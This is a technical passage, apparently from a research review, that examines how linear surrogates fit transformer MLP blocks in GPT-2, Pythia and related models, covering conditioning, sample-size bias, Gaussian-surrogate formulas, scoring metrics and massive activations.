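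The gap doesn't affect predictions, because new inputs lie in the same hyperplane. Adding $uv^\top$ to $W$, for any vector $u$, and subtracting $u\,(v^\top\beta)$ from $b$ leaves every prediction unchanged. Infinitely many matrices therefore fit a GPT-2 or Pythia block equally well. Ridge regression and the singular value decomposition both give the one with the smallest entries, but that choice is a convention, which matters when interpreting individual entries of $W$.

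RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so it imposes no such constraint. This helps explain how Erdogan and colleagues, who work with Llama and Mistral models, can invert $\mathrm{Cov}(x)$ without a penalty in their pseudocode. On GPT-2, the same code would fail or amplify rounding noise.

The other cause is a few coordinates with very large variance, which Whipp connects to the known "outlier features" of transformers. They raise the largest values in the spectrum, while LayerNorm reduces the smallest to zero, so in exact arithmetic the condition number for GPT-2 and Pythia would be infinite. Single precision can resolve ratios only up to roughly $10^7$, which is close to the reported values, so those values may partly reflect this limit.

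Unequal input variances alone do not worsen an exact, unpenalised fit. Mourtada shows that its expected error stays the same under any invertible linear change of the inputs, such as multiplying one coordinate by 100. That rescaling does affect a ridge fit, and it affects gradient descent much more.

### The under-trained baseline

Gradient descent starts from some matrix and repeatedly moves it a small step $\eta$ downhill. On half the average squared error, with centred data, each step changes the gap between the current matrix and the least-squares solution $W^*$ as follows:

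$$W - W^* \;\leftarrow\; (W - W^*)\,\big(I - \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(x)\big)$$

Each step multiplies the gap along a principal direction with variance $v$ by $1 - \eta v$. If the step size $\eta$ exceeds $2/v_{\max}$, the gap along the highest-variance direction grows, so the outlier coordinates limit how fast the gap can close along the other directions. With $\eta = 1/v_{\max}$, a direction with one ten-thousandth of the largest variance has 74% of its initial gap left after 3,000 steps and less than 1% after 50,000.

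Stopping gradient descent too early can make a linear map appear to fit much worse than it could. Whipp trained a linear layer by gradient descent to imitate GPT-2's second MLP block, and after 3,000 steps its $R^2$ was about 0.25. The exact least-squares solution for the same block has an $R^2$ of 0.95. He estimates that the trained layer needs about 50,000 steps to converge.

The error is especially misleading when the linear map is the baseline for a more complicated model. Whipp also fitted a layer that adds products of input directions to the linear map, and this layer converged within about 3,000 steps because it was parameterised differently. Comparing the two at that point would suggest that the products raise $R^2$ by about 0.70, when they raise it by only 0.002 over the exact linear solution.

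A poor fit from a linear baseline trained by gradient descent is therefore weak evidence of nonlinearity unless the baseline has been checked against the closed-form solution. If a closed-form solve is impractical, transforming the inputs so that all directions have equal variance before training keeps low-variance directions from slowing convergence.

### How many tokens a fit needs

Whipp calls the closed-form score the "linear ceiling". The solve finds the exact best map for the tokens in the fit, but that map isn't the best one for all text. The error comes from the MLP block's own nonlinearity, since the block contains no random noise. Over all text, the part of the output that the best map leaves unexplained has zero correlation with the inputs. In a finite sample, it has small chance correlations with them, and least squares fits those too. With more input dimensions, there are more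 chance correlations to fit.

For Gaussian inputs and an unexplained part that behaves like independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected extra error on new data has a known formula, which Mourtada gives as

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n - d - 1}$$

Adding the $\sigma^2$ that even the best map would leave, the total held-out error is about $n/(n-d)$ times the error of the best map. The apparent score is then

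$$R^2_{\text{apparent}} \approx 1 - (1 - R^2_{\text{true}})\,\frac{n}{n-d}$$

where $R^2_{\text{true}}$ is the score of the best affine map over all text of that kind. With $d = 2{,}560$ and $n = 10{,}000$ the factor is 1.34, and a true $R^2$ of 0.60 appears as 0.46. With a million tokens it appears as 0.60. Balogh used 10,000 tokens for all six of his models, and his penalty is too weak to change the calculation much:

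| Model | $d$ | Error inflation at 10,000 tokens | A true $R^2$ of 0.60 appears as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 1.08 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 Medium, Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 1.11 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 1.15 | 0.54 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 1.26 | 0.50 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 1.34 | 0.46 |

Small samples understate linearity most in wide models. Within a model, they lower the scores of the least linear blocks most, because the added error is proportional to the variance the best map leaves unexplained. At the width of Pythia-2.8B, a true score of 0.95 drops only to 0.93.

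#### Heavy tails and correlated tokens

These figures are close to the best case. Mourtada proves that, with independent Gaussian noise, the extra error of least squares is at least $\sigma^2 d/(n-d+1)$ for any distribution of inputs, which is almost exactly the Gaussian value. His proof uses leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the output at one data point affects the fit at that point. If $\ell$ is the leverage of a new point, the extra error is $\sigma^2$ times the average of $\ell/(1-\ell)$. The average leverage is always about $d/n$, but $\ell/(1-\ell)$ grows faster as $\ell$ rises, so uneven leverage increases the error.

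Transformer activations occasionally take extreme values, so leverage is likely to be uneven across tokens. For $d = 2{,}560$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the average leverage is 0.256. If half the tokens had leverage 0.05 and the other half 0.462, the inflation would rise from 1.34 to 1.46, and a true $R^2$ of 0.60 would appear as 0.42.

The formula also assumes that tokens are independent, but neighbouring tokens are not. If 10,000 tokens carried as much information as 5,000 independent ones, the factor at $d = 2{,}560$ would be 2.05, and a true 0.60 would appear as 0.18.

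#### Choosing the sample size

The Gaussian formula gives an inflation of about 1% at 100 tokens per input dimension, which is about 77,000 tokens for the smallest GPT-2 and 256,000 for Pythia-2.8B. Erdogan and colleagues fit their maps on 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens, about 524,000 in all. Their models have roughly 4,096 dimensions, so they used about 128 tokens per dimension.

Real tokens are neither Gaussian nor independent, so it is safer to check the sample size by refitting on half the documents and comparing the held-out scores. If the half-sample fit scores noticeably lower, the full sample is probably too small as well.

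The score on the fitting tokens offers another check because it is biased in the opposite direction. Under the same Gaussian assumptions, least squares reduces the error on those tokens to $(n-d)/n$ of its true value. In the example with a true $R^2$ of 0.60, the unexplained share is 0.30 on the fitting tokens and 0.54 on new ones. The square root of their product is 0.40, the true unexplained share.

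### Published fits that the sample size affects

The bias is modest in Whipp's main survey, where he fits on about 12,000 tokens with $d = 768$, which gives a factor of 1.07. By the formula, GPT-2's lowest score of 0.22 should be about 0.27, and scores near 1 should hardly change.

Differences between samples of text matter more than overfitting at this width. By the formula, doubling the number of tokens should have raised the score of GPT-2's block 10 by about 0.01, but in Whipp's larger run it rose by 0.07. The score of llama-160m's second block fell from 0.47 to 0.40. The effect of overfitting could be much larger for TinyLlama, the 2,048-dimensional model in his side check, where it alone could produce negative scores like those he reports for individual output coordinates.

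Balogh's results for Pythia-1B and Pythia-2.8B are the most exposed to sampling error. He reports swap costs rather than $R^2$, and there is no fixed conversion between them, but a noisier map will generally raise the cost. Two of his comparisons hold despite this problem. GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-410M have the same width and the same number of fitting tokens, so sample size is unlikely to explain the higher costs in Pythia. He also finds that the typical cost falls as Pythia models get larger. Sampling error works against that trend, so the fall would probably be steeper with more tokens.

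Balogh's claim of a sharp threshold at scale is harder to trust. Replacing the first MLP block with a linear surrogate raises perplexity by 17% in Pythia-160M, 10% in Pythia-410M, 27% in Pythia-1B and 513% in Pythia-2.8B. However, the input to Pythia's first MLP block depends only on the current token, so every occurrence of "the" contributes the same vector to the fit. The effective sample size is therefore closer to the number of distinct tokens than to 10,000.

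Balogh doesn't report the number of distinct tokens, but 10,000 tokens of English text usually contain only a few thousand. If there were 3,000, counting each as one data point would give inflation factors of 1.3, 1.5, 3.2 and 6.8 for the four models. With fewer than about 2,560, the map for Pythia-2.8B could fit its sample perfectly and still be badly wrong on any token outside that sample.

GPT-2 Large is consistent with this explanation. Its first MLP block comes after an attention block and receives position information, so repeated tokens reach it as different vectors, and replacing the block causes only 1.8% degradation. The explanation remains a conjecture until someone refits the Pythia-2.8B block on a much larger sample and checks whether the degradation stays near 513%, which would mean the threshold is real.

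## How activation functions and input statistics set the linear share

A hidden unit looks linear when its pre-activations, the inputs to its activation function, mostly stay on one straight stretch of that function. The same GELU can therefore be almost linear in one block and strongly nonlinear in another. If a block's inputs are Gaussian, simple formulas give the best linear map and each unit's linear share without regression.

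### Stein's lemma and the average Jacobian

The formulas rest on Stein's lemma. Let $z$ be Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and let $g$ be a function that doesn't grow too fast. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(g(z), z) = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[g'(z)]$$

The proof is an integration by parts. The Gaussian density $p$ satisfies $p'(z) = -(z-m)\,p(z)/\sigma^2$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[g'(z)] = \int g'(z)\,p(z)\,dz = -\int g(z)\,p'(z)\,dz = \frac{\mathbb{E}[g(z)(z-m)]}{\sigma^2}$$

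The slope of the least-squares line is the covariance divided by $\sigma^2$, so it equals the average slope of $g$. A ReLU has slope 1 when it is active and 0 otherwise, so its fitted slope is the fraction of time it is active.

The same holds for vectors. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, prove that for Gaussian inputs the least-squares matrix is

$$W = \mathbb{E}[J(x)]$$

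where $J(x)$ is the block's Jacobian at $x$. The matrices of the local Taylor expansions therefore average out to the matrix of the best single affine map.

### Computing the surrogate from the weights

Belrose and Rigg use the lemma to compute the surrogate from the block's weights and the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of its inputs. For a standard block, the pre-activations have means $W_{\text{in}}\mu + b_{\text{in}}$, and their variances are the diagonal entries of $W_{\text{in}}\Sigma W_{\text{in}}^\top$. These two numbers determine the average slope $s_i$ and the average output of each hidden unit. Collecting the slopes in a vector $s$ gives

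$$W = W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,W_{\text{in}}, \qquad b = W_{\text{out}}\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)] + b_{\text{out}} - W\mu$$

Deleting the activation function is the same as setting every $s_i$ to 1. The best linear map instead scales each unit by its average slope.

With $n$ for the standard normal density and $t = m/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$, the two quantities for each unit are:

| | Average output | Average slope |
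|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $m\,\Phi(m/\sigma) + \sigma\,n(m/\sigma)$ | $\Phi(m/\sigma)$ |
| GELU | $m\,\Phi(t) + \dfrac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\,n(t)$ | $\Phi(t) + \dfrac{m\,n(t)}{(1+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}$ |

For activation functions without such formulas, Belrose and Rigg use numerical integration. (Their printed equation for $\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)x]$ omits a term and holds only when $x$ has mean zero. The formulas above hold for any mean.)

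This method avoids the ill-conditioning that affects regression, because the inverse of $\Sigma$ cancels and never has to be computed. It also needs no recorded outputs, but it relies on the Gaussian assumption.

A gated unit multiplies $\phi(p)$ by $q$, where $p = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$ and $q = w_{\text{up}} \cdot x$ are its two projections. The product rule gives its average gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi'(p)\,q]\,w_{\text{gate}} + \mathbb{E}[\phi(p)]\,w_{\text{up}}$$

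For Gaussian inputs, $p$ and $q$ are jointly Gaussian, and Belrose and Rigg reduce both averages to integrals over a single variable.

### The linear share of one unit

The fitted line for one unit accounts for variance $s^2\sigma^2$, so the unit's linear $R^2$ is that number divided by the variance of its output. With pre-activations of variance 1, the results are:

| Mean pre-activation | Fraction of time ReLU is active | ReLU output variance | Unexplained by the line | ReLU $R^2$ | GELU $R^2$ |
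|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| −1 | 16% | 0.068 | 0.043 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.341 | 0.091 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.751 | 0.043 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Rarely active units have the lowest scores. A straight line fits a unit poorly when the unit is zero 98% of the time, but the error is small in absolute terms because the output hardly varies. The unexplained variance is the same at input means of 1 and −1, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) - z$ and subtracting a linear function does not change the error of the best linear fit. The scores differ only because the output variance is eleven times as large at a mean of 1.

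*The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (Philipp and Carbonell, 2018) provides a check on the value at mean zero. Philipp and Carbonell fitted the best line to several activation functions with standard normal inputs and report an error of 0.222 for ReLU. They divide the error by the power of the fitted signal, including its mean, so 0.222 converts to an $R^2$ of 0.73. The same conversion gives zero for $z^2$, about 0.93 for tanh and about 0.98 for the logistic sigmoid. Tanh and the sigmoid score high because they are S-shaped and nearly straight in the middle.

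ReLU's linear share depends only on the ratio of the pre-activations' mean to their standard deviation. GELU's also depends on the standard deviation itself because, as *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) notes, smoothing ReLU's corner introduces a scale. With a mean of zero, GELU's linear share is 0.93 at a standard deviation of 0.25, 0.83 at 0.5, 0.72 at 1 and 0.70 at 2, and it approaches ReLU's 0.73 at larger standard deviations. GELU is nearly linear when its pre-activations are close together, but no more linear than ReLU when their standard deviation is 1 or more.

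### Products in gated units

For a gated unit, the simplest case has no activation function, only the product of two projections. Suppose that they are independent, each with mean $m$ and variance 1, and write them as $m + a$ and $m + c$. Then

$$(m+a)(m+c) = m^2 + m(a + c) + ac$$

The middle term is linear and has variance $2m^2$. The last term has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with both $a$ and $c$, so no affine map can predict any of it. The linear share is

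$$R^2 = \frac{2m^2}{2m^2 + 1}$$

which is 0 at $m = 0$, 0.67 at $m = 1$ and 0.89 at $m = 2$. This calculation doesn't need Gaussian inputs. With a large mean, each projection acts mostly as a constant multiplier for the other, and the product looks linear.

Putting an activation function on the gate can make the unit more linear. With independent standard normal projections, the linear share is 0 for the plain product, 0.12 for a SwiGLU unit and 0.32 for a unit with a ReLU gate. The activation gives the gate a positive average instead of zero, so the other projection contributes to the output with a positive average weight.

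*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* freezes the activated gate at its value for one input, which leaves a function that is linear in the other projection and exact at that input. If the two projections are independent with mean zero, the best fixed surrogate instead uses the gate's average value, so it misses the output due to the gate's variation around that average.

### From units to a block

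A block's score is not the average of its units' scores, because $W_{\text{out}}$ combines the units before anyone measures the output. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the unexplained part of unit $i$ and $v_i$ the corresponding column of $W_{\text{out}}$. Under Gaussian inputs, the unexplained variance of the whole block is

$$\sum_i \sum_j (v_i \cdot v_j)\,\mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon_i, \varepsilon_j)$$

The terms with $i = j$ add up the units' own errors, each weighted by the squared length of its column. A rarely active unit can therefore add a lot to the total error if its output weights are large. The other terms can be positive or negative.

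Two ReLU units with opposite inputs show how much this matters. Each has a linear share of 0.73 when $z$ is standard normal:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = z, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = |z|$$

The difference between the two units' outputs is exactly linear because their errors cancel. In the sum, the linear parts cancel and the errors add, so the linear share is zero. Flipping the sign of one output weight therefore changes the linear share from 1 to 0, even though both units stay the same.

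### Balogh's explanation

Balogh argues that MLP blocks are so linear because GELU is approximately linear over most of its range, being close to $x$ above 1 and close to 0 below −3. He adds that the small nonlinear deviations average out across thousands of hidden units, by the law of large numbers.

The first part confuses piecewise linearity with linearity. ReLU is straight everywhere except at zero, yet with zero-mean Gaussian inputs the best linear fit leaves 27% of its variance unexplained. Its nonlinearity is the change in slope from 0 to 1, which matters whenever pre-activations fall on both sides of zero. *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) derives the second derivative of GELU as $n(z)(2 - z^2)$, where $n$ is the standard normal density, so GELU bends mostly near zero, where pre-activations are likely to be. The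 range between Balogh's own limits of −3 and 1 contains 84% of standard normal values, and 95% if the mean is −1.

Trained units may well have negative means. The units in *Through the Looking Glass* are below −0.752 nearly two thirds of the time. To match that, a Gaussian unit with variance 1 would need a mean of about −1.2, and its linear share would be below 0.25.

The averaging argument works only under certain conditions. In a block that sums 3,072 ReLU units with independent, standard normal pre-activations, the errors partly cancel, but the linear parts cancel to the same degree. The linear share of the sum is therefore still 0.73, as it would be for any number of units.

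Correlation between pre-activations can change the linear share of the sum. If every pair of units has a correlation of 0.1 and all the output weights are equal, the share rises to 0.97. The covariance between two units' linear parts is proportional to their correlation, while the covariance between their errors is roughly proportional to its square. With weak correlation, the linear parts therefore reinforce each other much more than the errors do. If half the weights change sign, the share falls to 0.71. Averaging can make a block nearly linear, but only if the output weights make the linear parts add up instead of canceling.

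Balogh also cites bilinear MLPs, which are gated blocks without an activation function and perform competitively in language models. He reasons that if the activation function matters so little, a linear approximation should capture most of what the block computes. But a bilinear block still multiplies two linear functions of its input, and the linear share of such a product can be zero.

Whipp gives the most direct evidence that GELU alone doesn't determine the linear share. GPT-2 and Pythia-160m both use GELU and have the same number of hidden units in each block, but in the sixth to tenth blocks GPT-2 scores between 0.22 and 0.40, while Pythia scores between 0.71 and 0.84. The trained weights and the inputs can explain this difference, unlike the activation function and unit count that the models share, because they set the mean and spread of each pre-activation and determine how the unit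 errors combine. Whipp doesn't report pre-activation statistics, so it is unclear which of these causes matters most.

### Belrose and Rigg's digit classifier

Belrose and Rigg used their method to test whether a network becomes less linear as it trains. They trained their ReLU digit classifier on the standard MNIST dataset, saved copies at intervals, and fitted the best linear and quadratic approximations to each copy. They expected the linear fit to start well and then get steadily worse, and the quadratic fit to worsen later.

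The errors of both fits fell in the first few hundred training steps. The linear error began to rise sharply between steps 500 and 1,000 and kept rising until about step 4,000, while the quadratic error stayed nearly constant. The paper interprets this rise as a phase in which the network learns to use pairwise products of its inputs. At the end of training, the quadratic fit still explained over 95% of the output variance.

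The initial fall contradicts their prediction, and it disappears when they compare the class probabilities of the network and the approximation using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. The later rise in the linear error appears with both measures, so it is the firmer result. It is also in the same direction as the results Razzhigaev and colleagues found for language models during pretraining, although their score includes the old residual stream.

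The inputs in these tests were samples from a mixture of Gaussians, one for each digit, with the means and covariances of the real images. The 95% figure therefore applies to synthetic digits. These are a reasonable stand-in for MNIST because people find it hard to tell them from real images, but there is no comparable evidence for text.

The quadratic fits were also only partly closed-form. An image of 784 pixels has 307,720 squares and pairwise products, and their covariance matrix has about 95 billion entries. Belrose and Rigg therefore started from the solution for standard normal inputs and improved it by gradient descent. GPT-2's 768 input coordinates would give almost as many squares and products.

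### Inputs that are not Gaussian

The central limit theorem offers some support for the Gaussian assumption, because a pre-activation is a weighted sum of hundreds of input coordinates. Philipp and Carbonell note that such sums are approximately standard normal in wide, randomly initialised networks with batch normalisation. But trained weights are not random, and transformer activations have heavy tails. If a unit puts a large weight on a coordinate that occasionally takes an extreme value, the unit's pre-activation has heavy tails too.

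For inputs with a smooth density $p$, Yan and colleagues give the exact difference between the least-squares matrix and the average Jacobian:

$$W - \mathbb{E}[J(x)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(y - \bar y)\,r(x)^\top\big], \qquad r(x) = \nabla \log p(x) + \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)$$

The vector $r(x)$ is zero everywhere only if the inputs are Gaussian. The difference therefore depends on how the inputs' departures from a Gaussian correlate with the block's output.

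A few outliers can make it very large. Consider the ReLU unit with mean −2 and variance 1, whose linear share is 0.09. Now let 1% of tokens have pre-activations around 20 instead, again with variance 1. For this mixture, three ways of choosing the slope give very different results, even if each gets the best possible bias:

| Method | Slope | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares on the actual distribution | 0.76 | 0.84 |
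| Gaussian formula with the actual mean and variance | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Average Jacobian | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The rare tokens supply almost all of the variance, so the least-squares line mainly connects them to the rest. Its $R^2$ is 0.84, even though the unit is off for most tokens and on for a few, which a line normally describes badly. A calculation that assumes Gaussian inputs can therefore greatly underestimate $R^2$, and the high $R^2$ is little evidence of how the unit behaves on ordinary tokens.

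Belrose and Rigg's mixture formula would handle this example correctly, because it includes the covariance between the means of the two groups. Using it on a language model requires a suitable set of groups, and text has no obvious groups like the ten digits.

Yan and colleagues measured the gap in Qwen3-8B and found that it shrinks towards the later layers. They approximated everything between a given layer and the end of the network, so their result does not show how large the gap is for one MLP block. Their estimate of the total error also adds the squared entries of the gap matrix $G$ without weighting them by the input covariance $\Sigma$. The extra error from the gap is $\mathrm{Tr}(G\Sigma G^\top)$, which a single high-variance input coordinate can dominate.

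A researcher can use the Gaussian formulas to compute one surrogate for a block from its weights and the mean and covariance of its inputs, fit another by regression, and score both on the same held-out tokens. If the regression surrogate scores much higher, the formulas do not reliably explain why that block looks linear.

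## Scoring the fit on held-out activations

A held-out $R^2$ summarizes the fit across hundreds of output coordinates in one number, and a single large coordinate can almost entirely determine it. The highest score in Whipp's survey, 0.996, is for a block where the surrogate barely predicts the typical output coordinate.

### Total and per-coordinate scores

Let $V_j$ be the variance of output coordinate $j$ on the test tokens, and $R^2_j$ the score for that coordinate alone. The squared error in that coordinate is then $V_j(1 - R^2_j)$ per token. Adding up the coordinates gives

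$$R^2 = \frac{\sum_j V_j\,R^2_j}{\sum_j V_j}$$

The total score is therefore an average of the per-coordinate scores, weighted by variance.

Suppose a block has 768 output coordinates. One has variance 10,000 and the surrogate predicts it perfectly. The other 767 have variance 1 and a score of 0.2 each. The total is

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 1 + 767 \times 0.2}{10{,}000 + 767} \approx 0.94$$

while the median per-coordinate score is 0.2. If the surrogate instead predicted the 767 small coordinates perfectly and missed the large one, the total would be 0.07.

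The weighting is well justified because an error in a large coordinate changes the residual stream more than the same relative error in a small one. The total also doesn't depend on the choice of axes, since rotating the output vectors leaves their squared lengths unchanged. Rotation does change the per-coordinate scores, because it mixes the coordinates. The median of those scores is a useful check on whether a high total reflects a good fit across many coordinates or only a few large ones.

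Readers also need to know which average a paper reports. The `r2_score` function in the Python library scikit-learn returns the unweighted mean of the per-coordinate scores by default, which would be 0.20 in the example.

### Cosine similarity and effective rank

Cosine similarity compares the directions of $y$ and $\hat y$ at each token and ignores their lengths. A surrogate whose predictions all had the right direction but half the right length would have a cosine of 1 and, if the outputs average zero, an $R^2$ of 0.75. The cosine also rises when all outputs share a large constant component, because even a constant prediction then points in roughly the right direction.

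An average cosine gives every token equal weight, whereas $R^2$ gives more weight to tokens with large outputs. The two can therefore rank blocks differently. In Whipp's detailed runs on GPT-2, block 1 has an $R^2$ of 0.95 and a cosine of 0.65, while block 10 has an $R^2$ of 0.74 and a cosine of 0.85. (Block numbers count from 0.)

Effective rank measures how many output directions account for the score. Whipp computes it by reduced-rank regression, which looks for the best linear map whose outputs vary along only $k$ directions. The solution has a simple form:

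1. Fit the full surrogate and compute its predictions $\hat y$.
2. Find the principal components of $\hat y$, the directions along which the predictions vary most.
3. Keep the part of each prediction that lies along the top $k$ components.

The effective rank is the smallest $k$ for which the reduced map reaches 90% of the full map's $R^2$. In the example above it is 1, because the large coordinate alone accounts for 98% of the score. If all 768 coordinates had equal variance, equal scores and uncorrelated predictions, the effective rank would be 692.

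Reduced-rank regression accounts for how much the inputs vary in each direction. A singular value decomposition of $W$ ignores this variation, so it would give a different answer. Like the total score, reduced-rank regression gives more weight to output coordinates with higher variance. An effective rank of 1 therefore means that one direction accounts for most of the explained variance, but other directions may still be important in the model. Dividing each output coordinate by its standard deviation before the regression would weight the coordinates equally. Whipp suggests this kind of rescaling as future work.

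### Error bars

The closed-form fit produces the same map every time on the same data, so repeating it with different random seeds gives no error bar. The uncertainty comes from the choice of text. To measure this uncertainty, a researcher can divide the documents into five or ten groups, fit on all but one group, score on the remaining group, and repeat until every group has served as the test set.

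The spread of these scores shows how much the result varies between texts. Dividing it by the square root of the number of groups doesn't give a valid standard error, because the fits share most of their data and so are not independent.

A bootstrap takes less computation because it needs only one fit. The researcher records the squared error and the squared deviation from the mean for each test document, then repeats two steps a thousand times: drawing documents at random with replacement and recomputing the ratio of the two sums. This captures the uncertainty from the test documents but not from the fitting documents. It also shows whether a few documents, or a few very large outputs, largely determine the score.

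### An early measurement on BERT

Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, fitted linear maps to the MLP blocks of BERT, a model that fills in masked words using the text on both sides. They wanted to write BERT's output as a sum of contributions from its parts, and the MLP blocks were the only obstacle. Since ReLU and GELU are almost linear for large inputs, trained blocks might have been approximately linear anyway.

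They ran 10,000 sentences of European Parliament proceedings, almost 900,000 tokens, through BERT and fitted a regression for each block. The regressions left between 30% and 60% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer. They concluded that BERT actively uses the nonlinearity.

Mickus and colleagues scored the maps on the same tokens they used for fitting. With 768 input dimensions and so many tokens, this should inflate the scores by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The scaling matters more. They "z-scaled" both inputs and outputs before fitting. If this means dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation over the sample, their score is an unweighted average over coordinates, so it is closer to Whipp's median than to his total. But they also use the term for the LayerNorm step that rescales a single vector, which would give a different score.

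### Whipp's depth profiles

Whipp reports these total held-out scores for GPT-2 and Pythia-160m, which have GELU blocks, and llama-160m, which has SwiGLU blocks:

| Block | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
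| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.59 |

Linearity varies with depth differently in each of the three models. GPT-2 is most linear near the start and least linear from block 5 to block 9. In Pythia, the scores rise over most of the second half. In llama-160m, three blocks score at least 0.90 and the rest score at most 0.59. Neighbouring blocks can also differ greatly, as blocks 3 and 4 of llama-160m do.

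#### Is linearity learned?

Whipp concludes that the linear share is "learned, not architectural". His main evidence is that GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same size and activation function but what he calls opposite profiles. The profiles are clearly different, but "opposite" is too strong, since the correlation between the two columns is only −0.23.

The comparison rules out activation function and width as the whole explanation, but not architecture in general, because the two models also differ in layout and position encoding. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, as *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) describes. Balogh notes that Pythia uses rotary encoding. This acts inside the attention blocks and adds no position vector to the stream. The training data differ too. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on its own collection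 of web pages, while the Pythia models learned from the Pile, a public collection of text.

The columns for Pythia and llama-160m have a correlation of 0.68, although Pythia has GELU blocks and llama-160m has SwiGLU blocks. The correlation comes almost entirely from blocks 0, 3 and 11, and without them it is 0.12. Both models use rotary encoding, which hints that an architectural choice other than the activation function might shape the profile, but a similarity that depends on three blocks is weak evidence for this.

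The variation within each model is better evidence for Whipp's claim. All twelve blocks of GPT-2 have the same design, but their scores range from 0.22 to 0.996, so the design can't explain the differences. A block's place in the stack might still matter, because it determines which inputs the block receives.

The existing Pythia models would allow a more direct test. According to *Tending Towards Stability* (2024), each of eight sizes comes in two versions, one trained on the Pile and the other on a deduplicated copy. The two 160m versions share an architecture, so a large difference between their profiles would point to training as the cause. EleutherAI also released 154 checkpoints of each Pythia model, which Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) used in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*. The checkpoints start with the untrained network, so scoring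 them in order would show when the profile appears.

### High scores with different causes

Whipp also reports the median per-coordinate score and the effective rank for several blocks with high totals:

| Block | Total $R^2$ | Median per-coordinate $R^2$ | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 202 |
| GPT-2, 1 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 1 |
| GPT-2, 2 | 0.996 | 0.16 | 1 |
| Pythia-160m, 0 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 376 |
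| Pythia-160m, 3 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Pythia-160m, 11 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 4 |
| llama-160m, 0 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 193 |

Block 2 of GPT-2 has the highest total score but the lowest median score across coordinates. One output direction supplies nearly all of its total, and the surrogate explains at most 16% of the variance in half of the coordinates. Block 0 of Pythia-160m has a lower total, but its surrogate predicts most coordinates well and uses hundreds of directions. If "nearly linear" means that a matrix predicts most of a block's output coordinates well, the term describes Pythia's block 0 but not GPT-2's block 2.

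Whipp sorts high-scoring blocks into two kinds, "low-rank, outlier-concentrated" and "high-rank, broadly linear". Pythia's block 11 fits neither, because its effective rank is only 4 but its median is 0.90, the highest in the table. This can happen when a few directions each involve nearly all of the coordinates, so a low rank alone doesn't show that the score comes from a single outlier coordinate.

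Whipp argues that the score of 0.996 for GPT-2's block 2 is still meaningful because replacing the block raises perplexity by only 0.77 points. His results table lists the 0.77 figure for block 1, so it can't support the claim about block 2.

Whipp's claim that the variance of GPT-2's outlier coordinate is about 100 times the median also needs correcting. If the other 767 coordinates score around 0.26, as in block 1, a ratio of 100 would give an overall score of at most about 0.35. A ratio of 10,000 would give 0.95, which matches the reported score. His root mean squared error for block 1, 0.342, also implies a ratio of roughly 10,000. He may have meant the standard deviation, which would be 100 times the median.

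### Massive activations as a possible cause

Such an outlier could come from massive activations, which are a few values in the residual stream that are far larger than the rest. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, define them as values with a magnitude above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. They found at most four among about 40,000 values in a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B.

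Massive activations occur in a few fixed coordinates and at very few tokens. In GPT-2, they occur only at the first token of a sequence. Their values hardly depend on the text. The largest one in LLaMA2-13B averages −1,277.5 with a standard deviation of 14.6 across 100 sequences. That model depends on its massive activations but uses them much like constants. When Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced them with their average values, perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 4.88, but setting them to zero raised it to 5,729.

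#### The evidence for GPT-2

*The Curious Case of the BOS Token* (Dial, 2025) traces the largest massive activation in the smallest GPT-2. Coordinate 447 reaches about 3,000 at the first position, and most of the increase comes from the MLP in layer 2. Dial appears to count layers from 0, which would make this the block that scores 0.996.

Ran-Milo and colleagues found that the position matters here rather than the token. They studied later tokens' strong attention to the first position, which depends on these large coordinates. Erasing the first token's embedding left 99.7% of this attention, while replacing the first position vector with the second left only 3%. Each of Whipp's 128-token sequences should therefore begin with a massive activation, whatever its first word is.

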